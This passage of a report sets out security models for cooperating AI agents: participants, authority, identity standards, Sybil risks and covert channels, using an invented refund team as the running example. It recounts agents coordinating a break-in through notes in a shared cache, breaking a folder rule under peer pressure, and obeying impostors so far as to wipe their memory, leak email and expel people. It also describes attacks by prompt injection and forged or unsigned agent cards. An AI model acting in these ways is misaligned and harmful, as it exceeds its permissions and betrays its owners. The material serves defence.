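# Security models for AI agents that work together: participants, channels, authority and stopping

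## What must a security model for cooperating agents answer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as an email account, a database or a payment service. Companies increasingly run agents in groups. One agent divides up the work, others read documents, write code or move money, and they pass each other messages, files, tasks and login credentials. Because each agent acts on what the others produce, a group can do harm that inspecting any single agent would not reveal. Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* describes a compromised research agent that hides instructions in its findings, and a financial agent that reads them and makes trades nobody intended. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) reports that most organisations Cisco covered planned to deploy agents, and 29 per cent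 said they were prepared to secure them.

A security model for cooperating agents describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, which parts of the system the defender relies on, and which rules software can check. It must also specify which agents may take part, where they may coordinate, what each can do through the others, and how someone can stop them.

### Terms, and a refund team

A participant is any separately addressable agent or person whose output can affect the others. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 197 works, draws the boundary of a multi-agent system this way but calls participants "principals". The count does not depend on the number of language models, so two participants may run on the same model, and a program that consults five models behind a single address is one participant. The operator is the person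 or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it.

A channel is anything through which one agent's output can reach another. Chat rooms, shared files and memory stores are channels, and so are systems that nobody intended for communication. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* reports that in July 2026, hundreds of agents under test at OpenAI left each other notes in a shared software cache and used them to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

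Computer security distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is a rule that lets a participant perform a given action on a given resource. Authority is everything the participant can bring about, directly or by getting others to act. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the difference with a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he still lacks permission. In a mailing-list post, Karp (2026) gives the example of a service that you have permission to call. If the service updates a database at your request, you have authority over that update.

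An enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that it works because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark some as commands and others as data. A hijacked agent is one whose output an attacker controls, usually through prompt injection.

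Take an invented retailer whose refund team has four agents and one human manager, all of whom read and post in one shared channel.

| Participant | Work | Permission beyond the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | Opens customer email and posts summaries | Read the mailbox |
| Coordinator agent | Turns summaries into tasks for the others | None |
| Payments agent | Issues refunds | Refund up to $500 per order |
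| Supplier's agent | Belongs to an outside company; reports on returned goods | None at the retailer |
| Manager | Oversees the team | Approve larger refunds |

A customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and falsely claims that the manager has agreed to a $480 refund. The reader agent posts a summary saying that order 4417 was damaged and that the manager has agreed to a $480 refund. The coordinator turns the summary into a task for the payments agent, which confirms that the order exists, that the amount is below $500 and that the request came from the coordinator, and then pays the refund.

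Each agent passes its own check. The reader agent cannot touch money and reported what the email contained. The coordinator assigned a kind of task it may assign, and the payments agent stayed within its limit. But somewhere between the email and the payment, the team lost the information that the approval was only the customer's claim. The customer had no permission over the retailer's money but gained authority over $480 of it through the payments agent. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. The $500 limit applies per order and does not cap the total loss, so a hundred such emails about a hundred orders could cost the retailer up to $50,000.

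The independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin also demonstrated such relays on real systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the French state's digital service and others, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). One agent passed on a malicious instruction as ordinary work, and the next carried it out because it trusted other internal agents. A flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, and one in Google's software for connecting agents to databases scored 8.

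### What goes into the model

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a security model as "a schematic description of a set of entities and relationships" through which a system provides particular security services. The model connects policies to mechanisms. For example, a system might have a policy that customers receive only the refunds they are owed, and use digital signatures as a mechanism to enforce it. The model specifies whose approval a refund needs, which record holds that approval, and which component checks the record before the refund is paid.

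*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives a worked example for agents that delegate to other agents. The assets to protect include company data, outgoing communication channels, irreversible actions such as transfers, and the audit log. The attacker can plant text in anything an agent reads, take full control of one participant in the chain, probe for limits by watching which actions succeed, and keep this up for a whole session. The attacker cannot forge signatures or break into the servers that decide and enforce policy. The trusted components are those servers, the approval service and the evidence store. Model outputs, retrieved documents and messages from other agents are untrusted, so the system treats them as data and never as authorisation.

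Muruaga also lists, among the model's limits, that it does not stop a compromised agent from making a bad choice within its permitted scope and declared task. The false refund on order 4417 satisfies the payments agent's rule if that rule is only "existing orders, up to $500".

A better rule has to be one that software can test. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, first define privilege escalation as any action outside *T*<sub>q</sub>, the smallest set of actions, including messages between agents, that a user's request *q* requires. The $480 refund fails this strict standard, but no program can look up *T*<sub>q</sub>, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. Their defence therefore attaches fixed labels to agents, tools and databases and enforces rules about which paths between them an action may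 follow. For the refund team, a comparable rule would be that the payment service pays only if the manager has signed an approval for that order and amount. A program can check this without judging what the customer deserves.

### Participation, place, authority and stopping

The refund team needs to know whether the participant posting as the supplier's agent is genuine, and who let it in. It needs to know every channel through which its members can influence each other, which may include more than the one the retailer set up. It also needs to know what authority each member has. The manager needs a way to stop the payments agent and any refunds already in the queue, preferably while the reader agent keeps opening mail.

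*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. It maps separately who can deliver a message, whose signatures authorise the payment, and who can ask the payment tool to act. These powers can be separate, since an agent may be able to relay a signed approval without having the right to sign one. For the signatures, the paper defines an "authority cut" as the smallest number of independent signers an attacker must compromise to obtain a valid approval of a false claim. The authority cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if any two of three signers must approve.

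In their experiments, agents built on the Nemotron and Llama models requested the protected action in 52.1 and 54.2 per cent, respectively, of trials with an invalid proof of approval. The check at the tool blocked all of these requests, as it was designed to do. The request rates are more informative, because anyone who measured only the requests would have judged the system unsafe in about half of these trials. If compromised signers produce a valid proof of a false claim, the check accepts it, because the tool verifies the signatures but cannot verify the claim itself.

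Authority is the hardest of these to judge from a settings page. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures it by identifying the smallest groups of participants that can bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 597 of these outcomes were achievable in the modes that ask for approval, and all 599 in Full Access mode. Full Access mainly removed the need for other participants' agreement, raising the share of achievable outcomes that the agent could bring about alone from 53 to 100 per cent. In another coding agent, OpenCode, a planning mode that blocks ordinary file editing left every outcome as reachable as before, because the agent could still edit files through the command line.

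By this measure, the refund team is weaker than it looks. Three agents handle the email before money moves, but the payment service needs only a call from the payments agent, so the smallest group that can issue a $500 refund is that agent alone. More agents add protection only if the payment service requires more than one of them to contribute.

### Attackers, and when cooperation is to blame

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by their starting position. An outsider controls content or services outside the system, like the author of the email about order 4417. A user-level attacker works through a legitimate interface, such as a login to the retailer's own console. A member attacker controls one or more participants, such as the supplier's agent. An infrastructure attacker controls shared machinery: the message store, the router, the monitoring service or the coordinator. Yang and colleagues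 include the coordinator here even when it is itself an agent. A threat model also has to list each attacker's powers, because two attackers who each control a member may differ in whether they can alter messages, invite newcomers or use delegated authority.

A failure in a group may not be caused by interaction between its participants. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure by the role interaction plays. An inherited failure would be much the same without interaction. An amplified failure could happen anyway, but interaction makes it more likely, longer-lasting, more widespread or more damaging. A failure created by combination appears only when participants or steps come together. An inherently collective failure involves a property that exists only between participants, such as collusion or vote manipulation.

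To tell the first three apart, an experimenter removes the link between the agents and checks whether the failure persists, changes in size or disappears. For a fair comparison, a single agent must have the same email, tools and $500 permission as the team. Simply disconnecting the retailer's payments agent would stop all refunds, so it would not show why the false one was paid. If the single agent pays the false refund as often as the team does, the weakness is an ordinary susceptibility to lies in email, and rearranging the team will not fix it. If the single agent usually notices that the approval is hearsay and the team usually does not, the relay is causing the failure.

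The test does not apply to failures that only a group can produce. If two agents must independently agree to a refund and they collude, removing one necessarily reduces the collusion rate to zero because the other has nobody to collude with. The experimenter has to keep the group and change how the agents interact, for example by masking particular lines of communication.

Few researchers have run either comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied effects that a single agent could also show, and 6 of the 21 included a single-agent run. Thirty-six studied effects with no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and 12 of the 36 varied the relation in question. Many works fall into both groups. Membership stayed fixed in 42 of the 44 works. In the other two, agents could create more agents, but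 only to a limited extent and under one administrator. These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether attacks on groups succeed, much less about whether cooperation is the reason, and almost none about strangers joining a running group. Success rates are also hard to compare across works, because 13 works report an "attack success rate" but count different events under that name.

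### Any agent's model may be hijacked

From here on, this report assumes that an attacker may control the output of any agent's model. A rule that only the model enforces, such as an instruction never to refund without approval, may still be worth having, but it does not count as a guarantee. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) similarly requires that an agent be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even if its every output comes from an attacker. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software for this purpose, but the standard does not depend on that product.

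Experience with attacks is one reason for the assumption. NVIDIA's red team spent six months testing agents and found that attackers routinely get around protections written into prompts and around second models set up as judges, according to the company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. The protections that held were deterministic and sat outside the model.

Rules in prompts also fail when nobody attacks. Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, asked an agent to write a finance report but forbade it to open the folder that held a file it needed. The agent could read a board with updates from ten scripted teammates. It opened the folder in 44 per cent of runs when no teammate reversed its position, and in 98 per cent when eight did. Direct arguments for breaking the rule reduced violations from 33 per cent to between 9 and 17 per cent. Check Point tuned the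 scenario to start the agent near a 50 per cent violation rate, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents break rules in ordinary use. But they show that teammates' posts can more than double the rate at which an agent breaks a fixed instruction, or cut it by roughly half or more.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, prove that no checker can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and delete the system's files if and only if that program halts. A perfect checker for such agents would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result does not rule out proving something about one narrow agent. An enforcement point avoids the difficulty because it examines each action as the agent attempts it and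 does not need to predict what the agent will do.

Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that treat every program as hostile, because some programs exist to enforce security and their dependable behaviour allows a tighter estimate of what the others can do. The assumption is consistent with this. Under it, language models are not trusted, but enforcement points are, since their code is short and fixed enough to examine. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports such a division in a team of four agents, where authorisation outside the model contained compromised behaviour even after an upstream agent's judgement had failed.

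Practitioners object that all this is too strict for low-stakes work. According to SC Media's sponsored article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, pilot projects have failed because their designers constrained the agents until they were useless, though the article still favours controls outside the model. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that controls should match an organisation's maturity, and that a company just starting to adopt language models does not need to trace every agent. In Muruaga's tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, his checks cut the rate of data theft from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero, but the agents' usefulness on legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. For an agent that sorts newsletters, that loss would outweigh the added security.

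The objection is right about the newsletters. But the assumption only limits what an operator may call a guarantee, and an operator may reasonably do without a guarantee where the worst outcome is a misfiled message. Graded rules already exist. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", for example, allows an agent to work without human approval if it does no more than two of the following: process untrusted input, reach sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world.

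In a group, it is hard to tell which work is low-stakes. The reader agent looks like the most harmless member of the refund team, and it easily passes the Rule of Two because it reads untrusted email but cannot spend money. The payments agent also passes if the retailer treats the coordinator's messages as trusted input. Yet the team as a whole does all three things the rule covers with no human in between, and the reader agent can move $500 at a time through its summaries. An operator who wants to relax an agent's controls therefore has to look at its authority, including what it can get other agents to do, because its own permissions may be trivial.

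## Which agents are taking part, and how does anyone know?

The refund team's member list includes the supplier's agent, and posts under that agent's name appear in the shared channel. The retailer has to decide what the name refers to before it can check that the posts come from the right program.

The name could refer to a model, such as a particular release of Claude or Kimi, or to a running instance, meaning one process with its own memory and conversation history. It could also refer to a role, such as "whatever reports on returned goods", which the supplier may fill with different instances at different times, or to an owner, the person or company that controls the agent and is responsible for what it does.

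Different purposes require different names. If the reader agent and the payments agent run on the same model, the model's name cannot distinguish them. The $500 limit belongs to the payments role, so it should still apply after a restart. The manager must be able to name the instance to stop one misbehaving process, and the retailer must be able to name the supplier to recover money.

Agents can confuse accounts with instances. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Flux that worked through Discord, a chat platform. Flux read its own earlier messages, which carried its own account ID, and concluded that a second instance of itself was posting. It then published its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed second instance, and took about six minutes to sort out the mistake. The account ID was correct on every message, but it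 didn't show which instance had posted.

### Identification, authentication and admission

Identification is a participant's claim to a name. Authentication checks that claim, usually by testing whether the participant holds a secret key that only the named participant should have. Admission is the operator's decision to let a participant into a group or channel. The supplier's agent may pass authentication even though the retailer stopped dealing with that supplier last month.

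Shapira and colleagues tested what happens when agents rely on their own judgement. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, a place on a Discord server and unrestricted command-line access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The eleven main cases range from an agent that disabled its own email to a pair that kept answering each other for at least nine days.

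The agents did most of what non-owners asked, provided it did not look harmful, including running commands, listing directories and transferring files. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, told it that time was running out, and asked for a list of all messages since the previous day. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. After a further request, it sent the full text of nine emails that did not concern him. Ash had correctly identified him as a non-owner, but no rule outside the model defined what non-owners could request.

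A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted them as Chris. It followed their instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, take a new name and reassign administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash send a defamatory emergency warning to its whole mailing list.

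Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, and point out that this works only on platforms that have such IDs. It would also be safer for an enforcement point, such as the software that delivers messages to the model, to compare the sender's ID with the owner's.

In another case, two agents reached the right answer through an identity check that proved nothing. A researcher emailed the agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. They then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was really him, and the reply said yes, but an impostor in control of the account would have given the same reply. The agents also treated each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account. They needed confirmation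 through a channel that the suspected impostor did not control.

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for counterexamples and say they did not try to estimate rates. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded through a private channel, and they did not document every failed attempt, so the success rate is unknown. The software was also new and had many faults. Even so, one successful takeover is a strong reason for an operator not to rely on an agent's own judgement of who is speaking.

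### Certificates from the platform

Companies that run thousands of ordinary programs have long needed a way for each program to identify any other program that calls it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. The procedure for the retailer's payments agent would be as follows.

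1. An administrator registers a name for the payments agent, together with properties that the real process should have, such as the system account it runs under and the software image it starts from.
2. When the process starts, it asks a SPIRE service on the same machine for an identity. It presents no password. The service asks the operating system or container platform what is at the other end of the connection and compares the answer with the registered properties. This step is called attestation.
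3. If the properties match, the process receives a private key and a certificate, signed by the retailer's SPIRE server, that ties the key to the registered name. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires.
4. When the payments agent calls the payment service, each side presents its certificate. Each checks the signature on the other's certificate and makes the other prove that it holds the matching private key. The payment service then applies its rules to the name it has verified.

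The usual alternative is to give the agent a long-lived key or password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post drawing on public comments about the concept paper, warns that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that has a copy can use it. People leave these keys in configuration files and logs. Many also give agents their own login details, and then nobody can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent did something. SPIFFE uses no password that could be copied into a configuration file, and a stolen certificate and key soon stop working.

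This kind of identity is only as precise as the properties in the register. If the retailer starts two identical copies of the payments agent, both match and normally receive the same name, so the certificate identifies the role but not the instance. If a software framework runs the reader agent and the payments agent inside one process, the platform identifies them as a single program. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that sells identity software, proposed in its comments to NIST that each agent should run in its own environment, with its own storage, computing power and network access, and that the operator should attach the identity to that environment. The reader and payments agents would then have separate names, but the operator would have to run more environments.

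The certificate is also only as trustworthy as the authority that signs it. The supplier has its own servers and signing authority. If the two companies exchange public keys, the retailer's programs can verify certificates from the supplier's platform. The retailer then knows that the supplier vouches for the process, but still has to trust the supplier about what the process is.

### Cards for agents from outside

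Two companies that have never exchanged keys need another way to start identifying each other's agents. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol that lets agents from different makers find each other and pass work to one another. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a standard location on its web domain. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, capabilities and skills, and the addresses where the agent accepts work.

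*Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, explains that anyone who can alter or replace a card can direct calls to a different host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the agent lacks. If someone forged a supplier's card, the retailer could end up sending reports about customers' returns to a stranger's server.

A2A allows the publisher to sign the card, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the procedure in the current version. The publisher first converts the card to a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes with a private key and attaches the signature, noting which key it used and where to find the matching public key. The client converts the card in the same way, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even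 one character of the address.

This protects the card's contents, but as Ghumare stresses, it does not show whether the organisation behind the key should be given any work. An attacker can write a card in the supplier's name, sign it with a new key and link to that key in the card. A client that fetches whatever key the card links to will find the signature valid. The retailer must therefore already know which keys or domains belong to the supplier. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that an operator must also decide which signing methods to accept and what to do when a publisher revokes, or withdraws, a key.

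A simpler attack is to delete the signature from an agent card, since signatures are optional. The article reports that publishers may sign their cards and that clients should verify signatures when present, so a client that takes this literally could accept a card whose signature was removed. In AG2's framework, signing and verifying are separate features, and a developer has to switch on each one. A careful retailer would refuse an unsigned card from a partner that normally signs.

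Even a correctly signed card from the right company is untrusted input. Its descriptions and example requests go into the client's model, and Ghumare cites a Palo Alto Networks analysis of cards that carry prompt injections in those fields. The client's ordinary software can read the address and login requirements without showing the descriptions to a model.

### Registries with contact rules

A2A has no standard registry, so each operator must build or buy its own index of agents. SAGA, a design that Syros, Suri and colleagues published in 2025, combines a registry with rules on who may contact whom.

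A person registers with a central service, the Provider, which verifies their identity. The person then registers agents and supplies each agent's public keys, network address and contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and how many times. The agent also stores a supply of one-time keys with the Provider.

Suppose the supplier's agent needs to contact the retailer's coordinator. It asks the Provider, which looks up the coordinator's contact policy. If the policy allows the contact, the Provider sends the agent the coordinator's address and one of the coordinator's one-time keys. The agent then contacts the coordinator directly, and the two use their keys to compute a shared secret that the Provider does not learn. The coordinator returns a token, a digital credential that it will check on later requests. The token expires after a set time or number of uses, and the agent must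 then get another one-time key from the Provider.

The retailer can end the relationship by changing the contact policy, after which the Provider gives out no more keys. A token already in use remains valid until it expires, unless the coordinator refuses it. Short-lived tokens reduce this delay, but agents must then contact the Provider more often.

SAGA comes closer to real admission than a signed card does, because the owner decides in advance which agents to admit and software outside the model applies the decision. It also concentrates trust in the Provider, which, if dishonest, could register false agents or refuse to introduce honest ones. Even an honest Provider learns which agents contact which. The contact policy does not restrict what an approved agent writes once a conversation begins.

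### A membership list built into the keys

SAGA governs contact between pairs of agents. In a larger group, the agents also need to agree on who the members are. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a 2023 internet standard for encrypted group chat, ties this agreement to the keys that protect the messages.

An MLS group passes through numbered periods called epochs. In each epoch, all members share a secret from which they derive the keys for their messages, and any change in membership starts a new epoch with a new secret. To add the supplier's agent, an existing member takes a public key that the agent has published, tells the group about the addition, and sends the agent a welcome message that only it can decrypt. This message contains what the agent needs to compute the new epoch's secret. The agent cannot reverse the computation to recover the secrets of earlier epochs, so it cannot read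 messages from before it joined.

To remove the supplier's agent, a remaining member generates fresh secret material and encrypts it so that only the other remaining members can read it. They compute the new epoch's secret from it. The removed agent may still intercept encrypted messages, but it can no longer read them or write new ones that the group will accept. It keeps everything it has already read.

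MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a tree so that removing one takes few encryptions, even in a large group. Each branch has a key pair, and a member knows the private keys on the path from its own leaf to the root. The member who carries out a removal can therefore encrypt new key material once for a whole branch instead of once for each member on it. In a well-maintained tree, the number of encryptions grows roughly with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group of a thousand needs roughly ten or twenty. The members also confirm in every epoch that they hold the same membership list, which prevents the server from showing different lists to different members unnoticed.

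The standard leaves it to the application to decide who should belong to the group. If the retailer's software lets any member add others, a hijacked coordinator can add an attacker's agent and every cryptographic check will still pass. To prevent this, the retailer would have to program every member's software to reject any addition that lacks, for example, the manager's signature. MLS also controls only messages sent through the group, so it doesn't cover notes left in a shared software cache, like those in the Hugging Face break-in.

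### Agents that create other agents

An agent may also start new agents. For example, the coordinator might create three helpers to sort summaries. If the helpers use the coordinator's credential, the logs show one participant instead of four. The problem grows each time an agent starts another. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes a service at the end of such a chain that receives only the last agent's credential and often cannot determine who made the original request or what limits that person set.

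NIST's blog post recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. If one agent creates another, the new agent's identity record would also need to name its parent. The platform should issue this identity, because a parent that can sign identities for its children can create any number of them. Which permissions a child inherits is a separate decision from whether it receives an identity.

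The number of identities matters most when a group makes decisions by counting its members. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) sets out the classical result in distributed computing that a group can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty (*n* > 3*f*, where *n* is the number of members and *f* the number that are faulty). Faulty members include those that crash and those that lie, even if they tell different members different things.

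Suppose ten agents vote on whether to release a batch of refunds, and up to three of them may be faulty. This meets the condition that fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. The group cannot wait for all ten votes, because the faulty three may never answer, so it acts on seven matching votes. Any two sets of seven agents share at least four members, since 7 + 7 − 10 = 4. At most three of those four are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest agent does not vote both ways. The group therefore cannot both approve and refuse the same batch.

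Now one faulty agent creates a copy of itself and the group admits the copy, so four of its eleven members are faulty. The group can still count on only seven answers, because four members may stay silent. But two sets of seven drawn from eleven may overlap in only three members, and all three may be faulty. Those three can tell one half of the group that they approve and the other half that they refuse, and each half will see seven matching votes. To tolerate four faulty members, the group would need at least thirteen members, one more than three times four. The refund team's four agents, if they voted this way, could tolerate one faulty member, and a single copy of that member would break the guarantee.

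Some forms of agreement can survive more faults than the bound allows if members sign their messages and the network delivers them within a known time. Even within the bound, honest members are guaranteed to agree but not to be right. Ten honest agents that have all read the same forged approval can agree to pay. If all ten run on the same model, one malicious document may hijack them together, taking the number of faulty members from zero to ten without any new member joining.

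In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many identities. John Douceur showed in 2002 that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources. Agents make these attacks easy, since adding a participant may require only starting another process. Authentication alone doesn't prevent them, because a copy of an agent that matches the registered properties will receive a valid SPIFFE certificate.

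The defence is to limit votes, while the number of agents can stay unlimited. The retailer can assign ten voting seats and let any number of other copies work without a vote. In a group that spans several companies, each verified owner can have one vote however many agents it runs. Both rules need someone outside the voting group to control admission, and the second also needs reliable checks on owners, such as SAGA's registration step. There is little experimental evidence for choosing between them, since hardly any experiments have let membership change.

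### Should an agent's identity last?

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should last only for a task. They also asked whether operators should tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this. The planned project concerns agents inside enterprises and, at least at first, leaves out identifying and controlling external agents from untrusted sources. It covers the retailer's payments agent but not an unfamiliar supplier's agent.

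The formal comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a NIST talk in November, reports more than 600 responses in total and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). The draft project description is still to come, so operators do not yet have a practice guide from NIST.

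The argument for lasting identifiers is accountability. NIST's blog post gives the examples of financial transactions and health records, where an organisation must be able to prove afterwards who did what. An investigator at the retailer needs to link a false report in March to another by the same agent in June. If an agent can change its identifier after every fraud, it returns with a clean record, and the group cannot ban it because it cannot recognise it.

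The objection to lasting identifiers is that they let others track an agent's owner across services. If a personal shopping agent shows the same name to a pharmacy, an insurer and an employer's website, the three can combine their records and learn things about its owner that none of them knew alone. A related worry is that competitors and attackers, as well as customers, can read a public agent card that lists everything the agent can do.

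OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, offers a partial answer by letting an issuer give each service a different identifier for the same user. The pharmacy could then recognise the agent on its next visit, but the pharmacy and the insurer could not use the identifiers to match their records. They also could not warn each other about a fraudulent agent without the issuer's help. The privacy risk remains, but moves to the issuer, which knows every link and is therefore an attractive target for thieves and governments. This seems a reasonable trade-off for personal agents if the issuer must follow published rules about when it reveals a link.

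Inside a company, an agent can have both fixed and temporary identifiers. The retailer can keep one permanent name for the payments role, add a new identifier for each instance, and issue credentials that last an hour. NIST's blog post also favours short-lived credentials for short-lived agents, but with a required link to whoever operates them. The post describes consumer agents as the harder case, because a business has little control over a stranger's agent and may not be able to tell it from a human, especially when the human has given it a password.

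### A hijacked agent keeps its identity

All these mechanisms check a process, a key or an owner, and prompt injection changes none of them. When the retailer's reader agent opens an email with hidden instructions, it remains the same process, started from the same software under the same system account. SPIRE will keep renewing the agent's certificate every hour. The agent's messages in an MLS group will still decrypt correctly, and its card, if it has one, will still have a valid signature.

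In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher controlled Ash this way without impersonating anyone. He persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for its Discord server with him on an outside web page that he could edit, and Ash kept a link to the page in its memory file. He later added invented holidays with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. He also added a list of banned members, and when he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed several people from the server, including researchers in the study. Ash shared the document with other agents without being asked. Checking the account ID would have confirmed that all of these actions came from Ash's real account.

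Stronger authentication prevents or exposes some related attacks. If a service requires proof of a private key with each request, a thief who copies only the token cannot use it from another machine. An operator can also extend attestation to cover the model file and the standing instructions, which would expose a swapped model or an edited prompt. Neither measure covers the text that the agent reads while it works, because its job involves reading new text, such as incoming email, that the operator cannot register in advance.

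With complete authentication, the log for order 4417 would have correctly named the retailer's own agent at every step, but the payments agent would still have paid the false refund.

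## Where does the coordination happen?

The log for order 4417 records the right agent at every step, but it covers only what the refund team posted in its own channel. If the reader agent had also left a note in a folder that the payments agent reads, the log would not include it. The retailer therefore needs a list of all the team's channels, including the unintended ones.

### Channels the operator sets up

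The simplest channel is a direct message from one agent to another, as in the A2A protocol. The operator can record the message at either end, or on the way if it passes through a gateway the operator runs. The record is incomplete when the other agent belongs to someone else. The retailer can log everything it exchanges with the supplier's agent, but it can't see whom that agent contacts next.

In a group conversation, participants post to a shared space. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) describes a version from a framework called OFP, in which a "convener" agent manages the conversation and decides who speaks next. The operator gets one transcript with every message in order, which makes this channel easy to inspect. But an attacker can reach every participant with a single malicious post. The transcript shows who could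 have read a message, but not which agents acted on it.

A task queue is a list of jobs from which agents take their work. The operator can see who added each job, who took it and how it ended, and can cancel jobs that have not started. But a job usually contains an instruction without the reasons for it. "Refund $480 on order 4417" looks the same in the queue whether the manager approved it or a customer invented the approval.

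Shared memory, which some designers call a blackboard, is a store where agents leave facts and partial results for others to use. Gosmar and Dahl compare it to the tuple spaces of older distributed systems, where one program puts a record in a common store and any program looking for that kind of record can find it. Entries aren't addressed to anyone, so an operator can use a log of changes to find out who wrote an entry, but needs a log of reads to find out which agents it may have influenced.

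### Entries that outlast their authors

A stored entry can affect agents for as long as they read the store. Suppose the reader agent, misled by the email about order 4417, writes in the team's shared memory that the manager approves refunds of up to $480 for damaged goods. That night the retailer restarts the reader agent with a clean history. Three weeks later, a new instance of the payments agent loads the shared memory and treats the entry as company policy. The manager searches that day's messages but doesn't find the cause.

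Two agents can influence each other in this way without running at the same time. To trace the influence, the retailer would have to record the author, date and source of every entry, and which instances read it. Even then, the date may mislead if the entry is a link, like the one in Ash's memory file, because someone can change the linked page without changing the entry.

### The confinement problem

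Butler Lampson described the problem of unintended channels in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass it to anyone else. The program could write the data to a file that the program's owner reads later (a storage channel), hide it in a legitimate output such as the customer's bill (a legitimate channel), or vary the computer's load in a pattern that another program can measure (a covert channel). Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels that nobody intended to carry information at all.

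His strictest solution, total isolation, forbids the program from calling any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so he also considered a looser rule that lets a confined program call others, as long as any the customer does not trust are confined too. Otherwise, an untrusted program anywhere in the chain of calls could leak the data.

In a group of agents, any resource that one agent can write and another can read is therefore a channel. Writing includes anything that changes what another agent can observe. An agent that only downloads a file may leave a trace in a cache, and an agent that locks a file makes it unavailable to others. Reading includes seeing a file's name, its size or an error message. An operator cannot close every channel while agents share hardware, but the channels differ greatly in capacity. Changes in a computer's workload carry information slowly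 and unreliably, while a shared folder can carry whole programs.

### An inventory for the refund team

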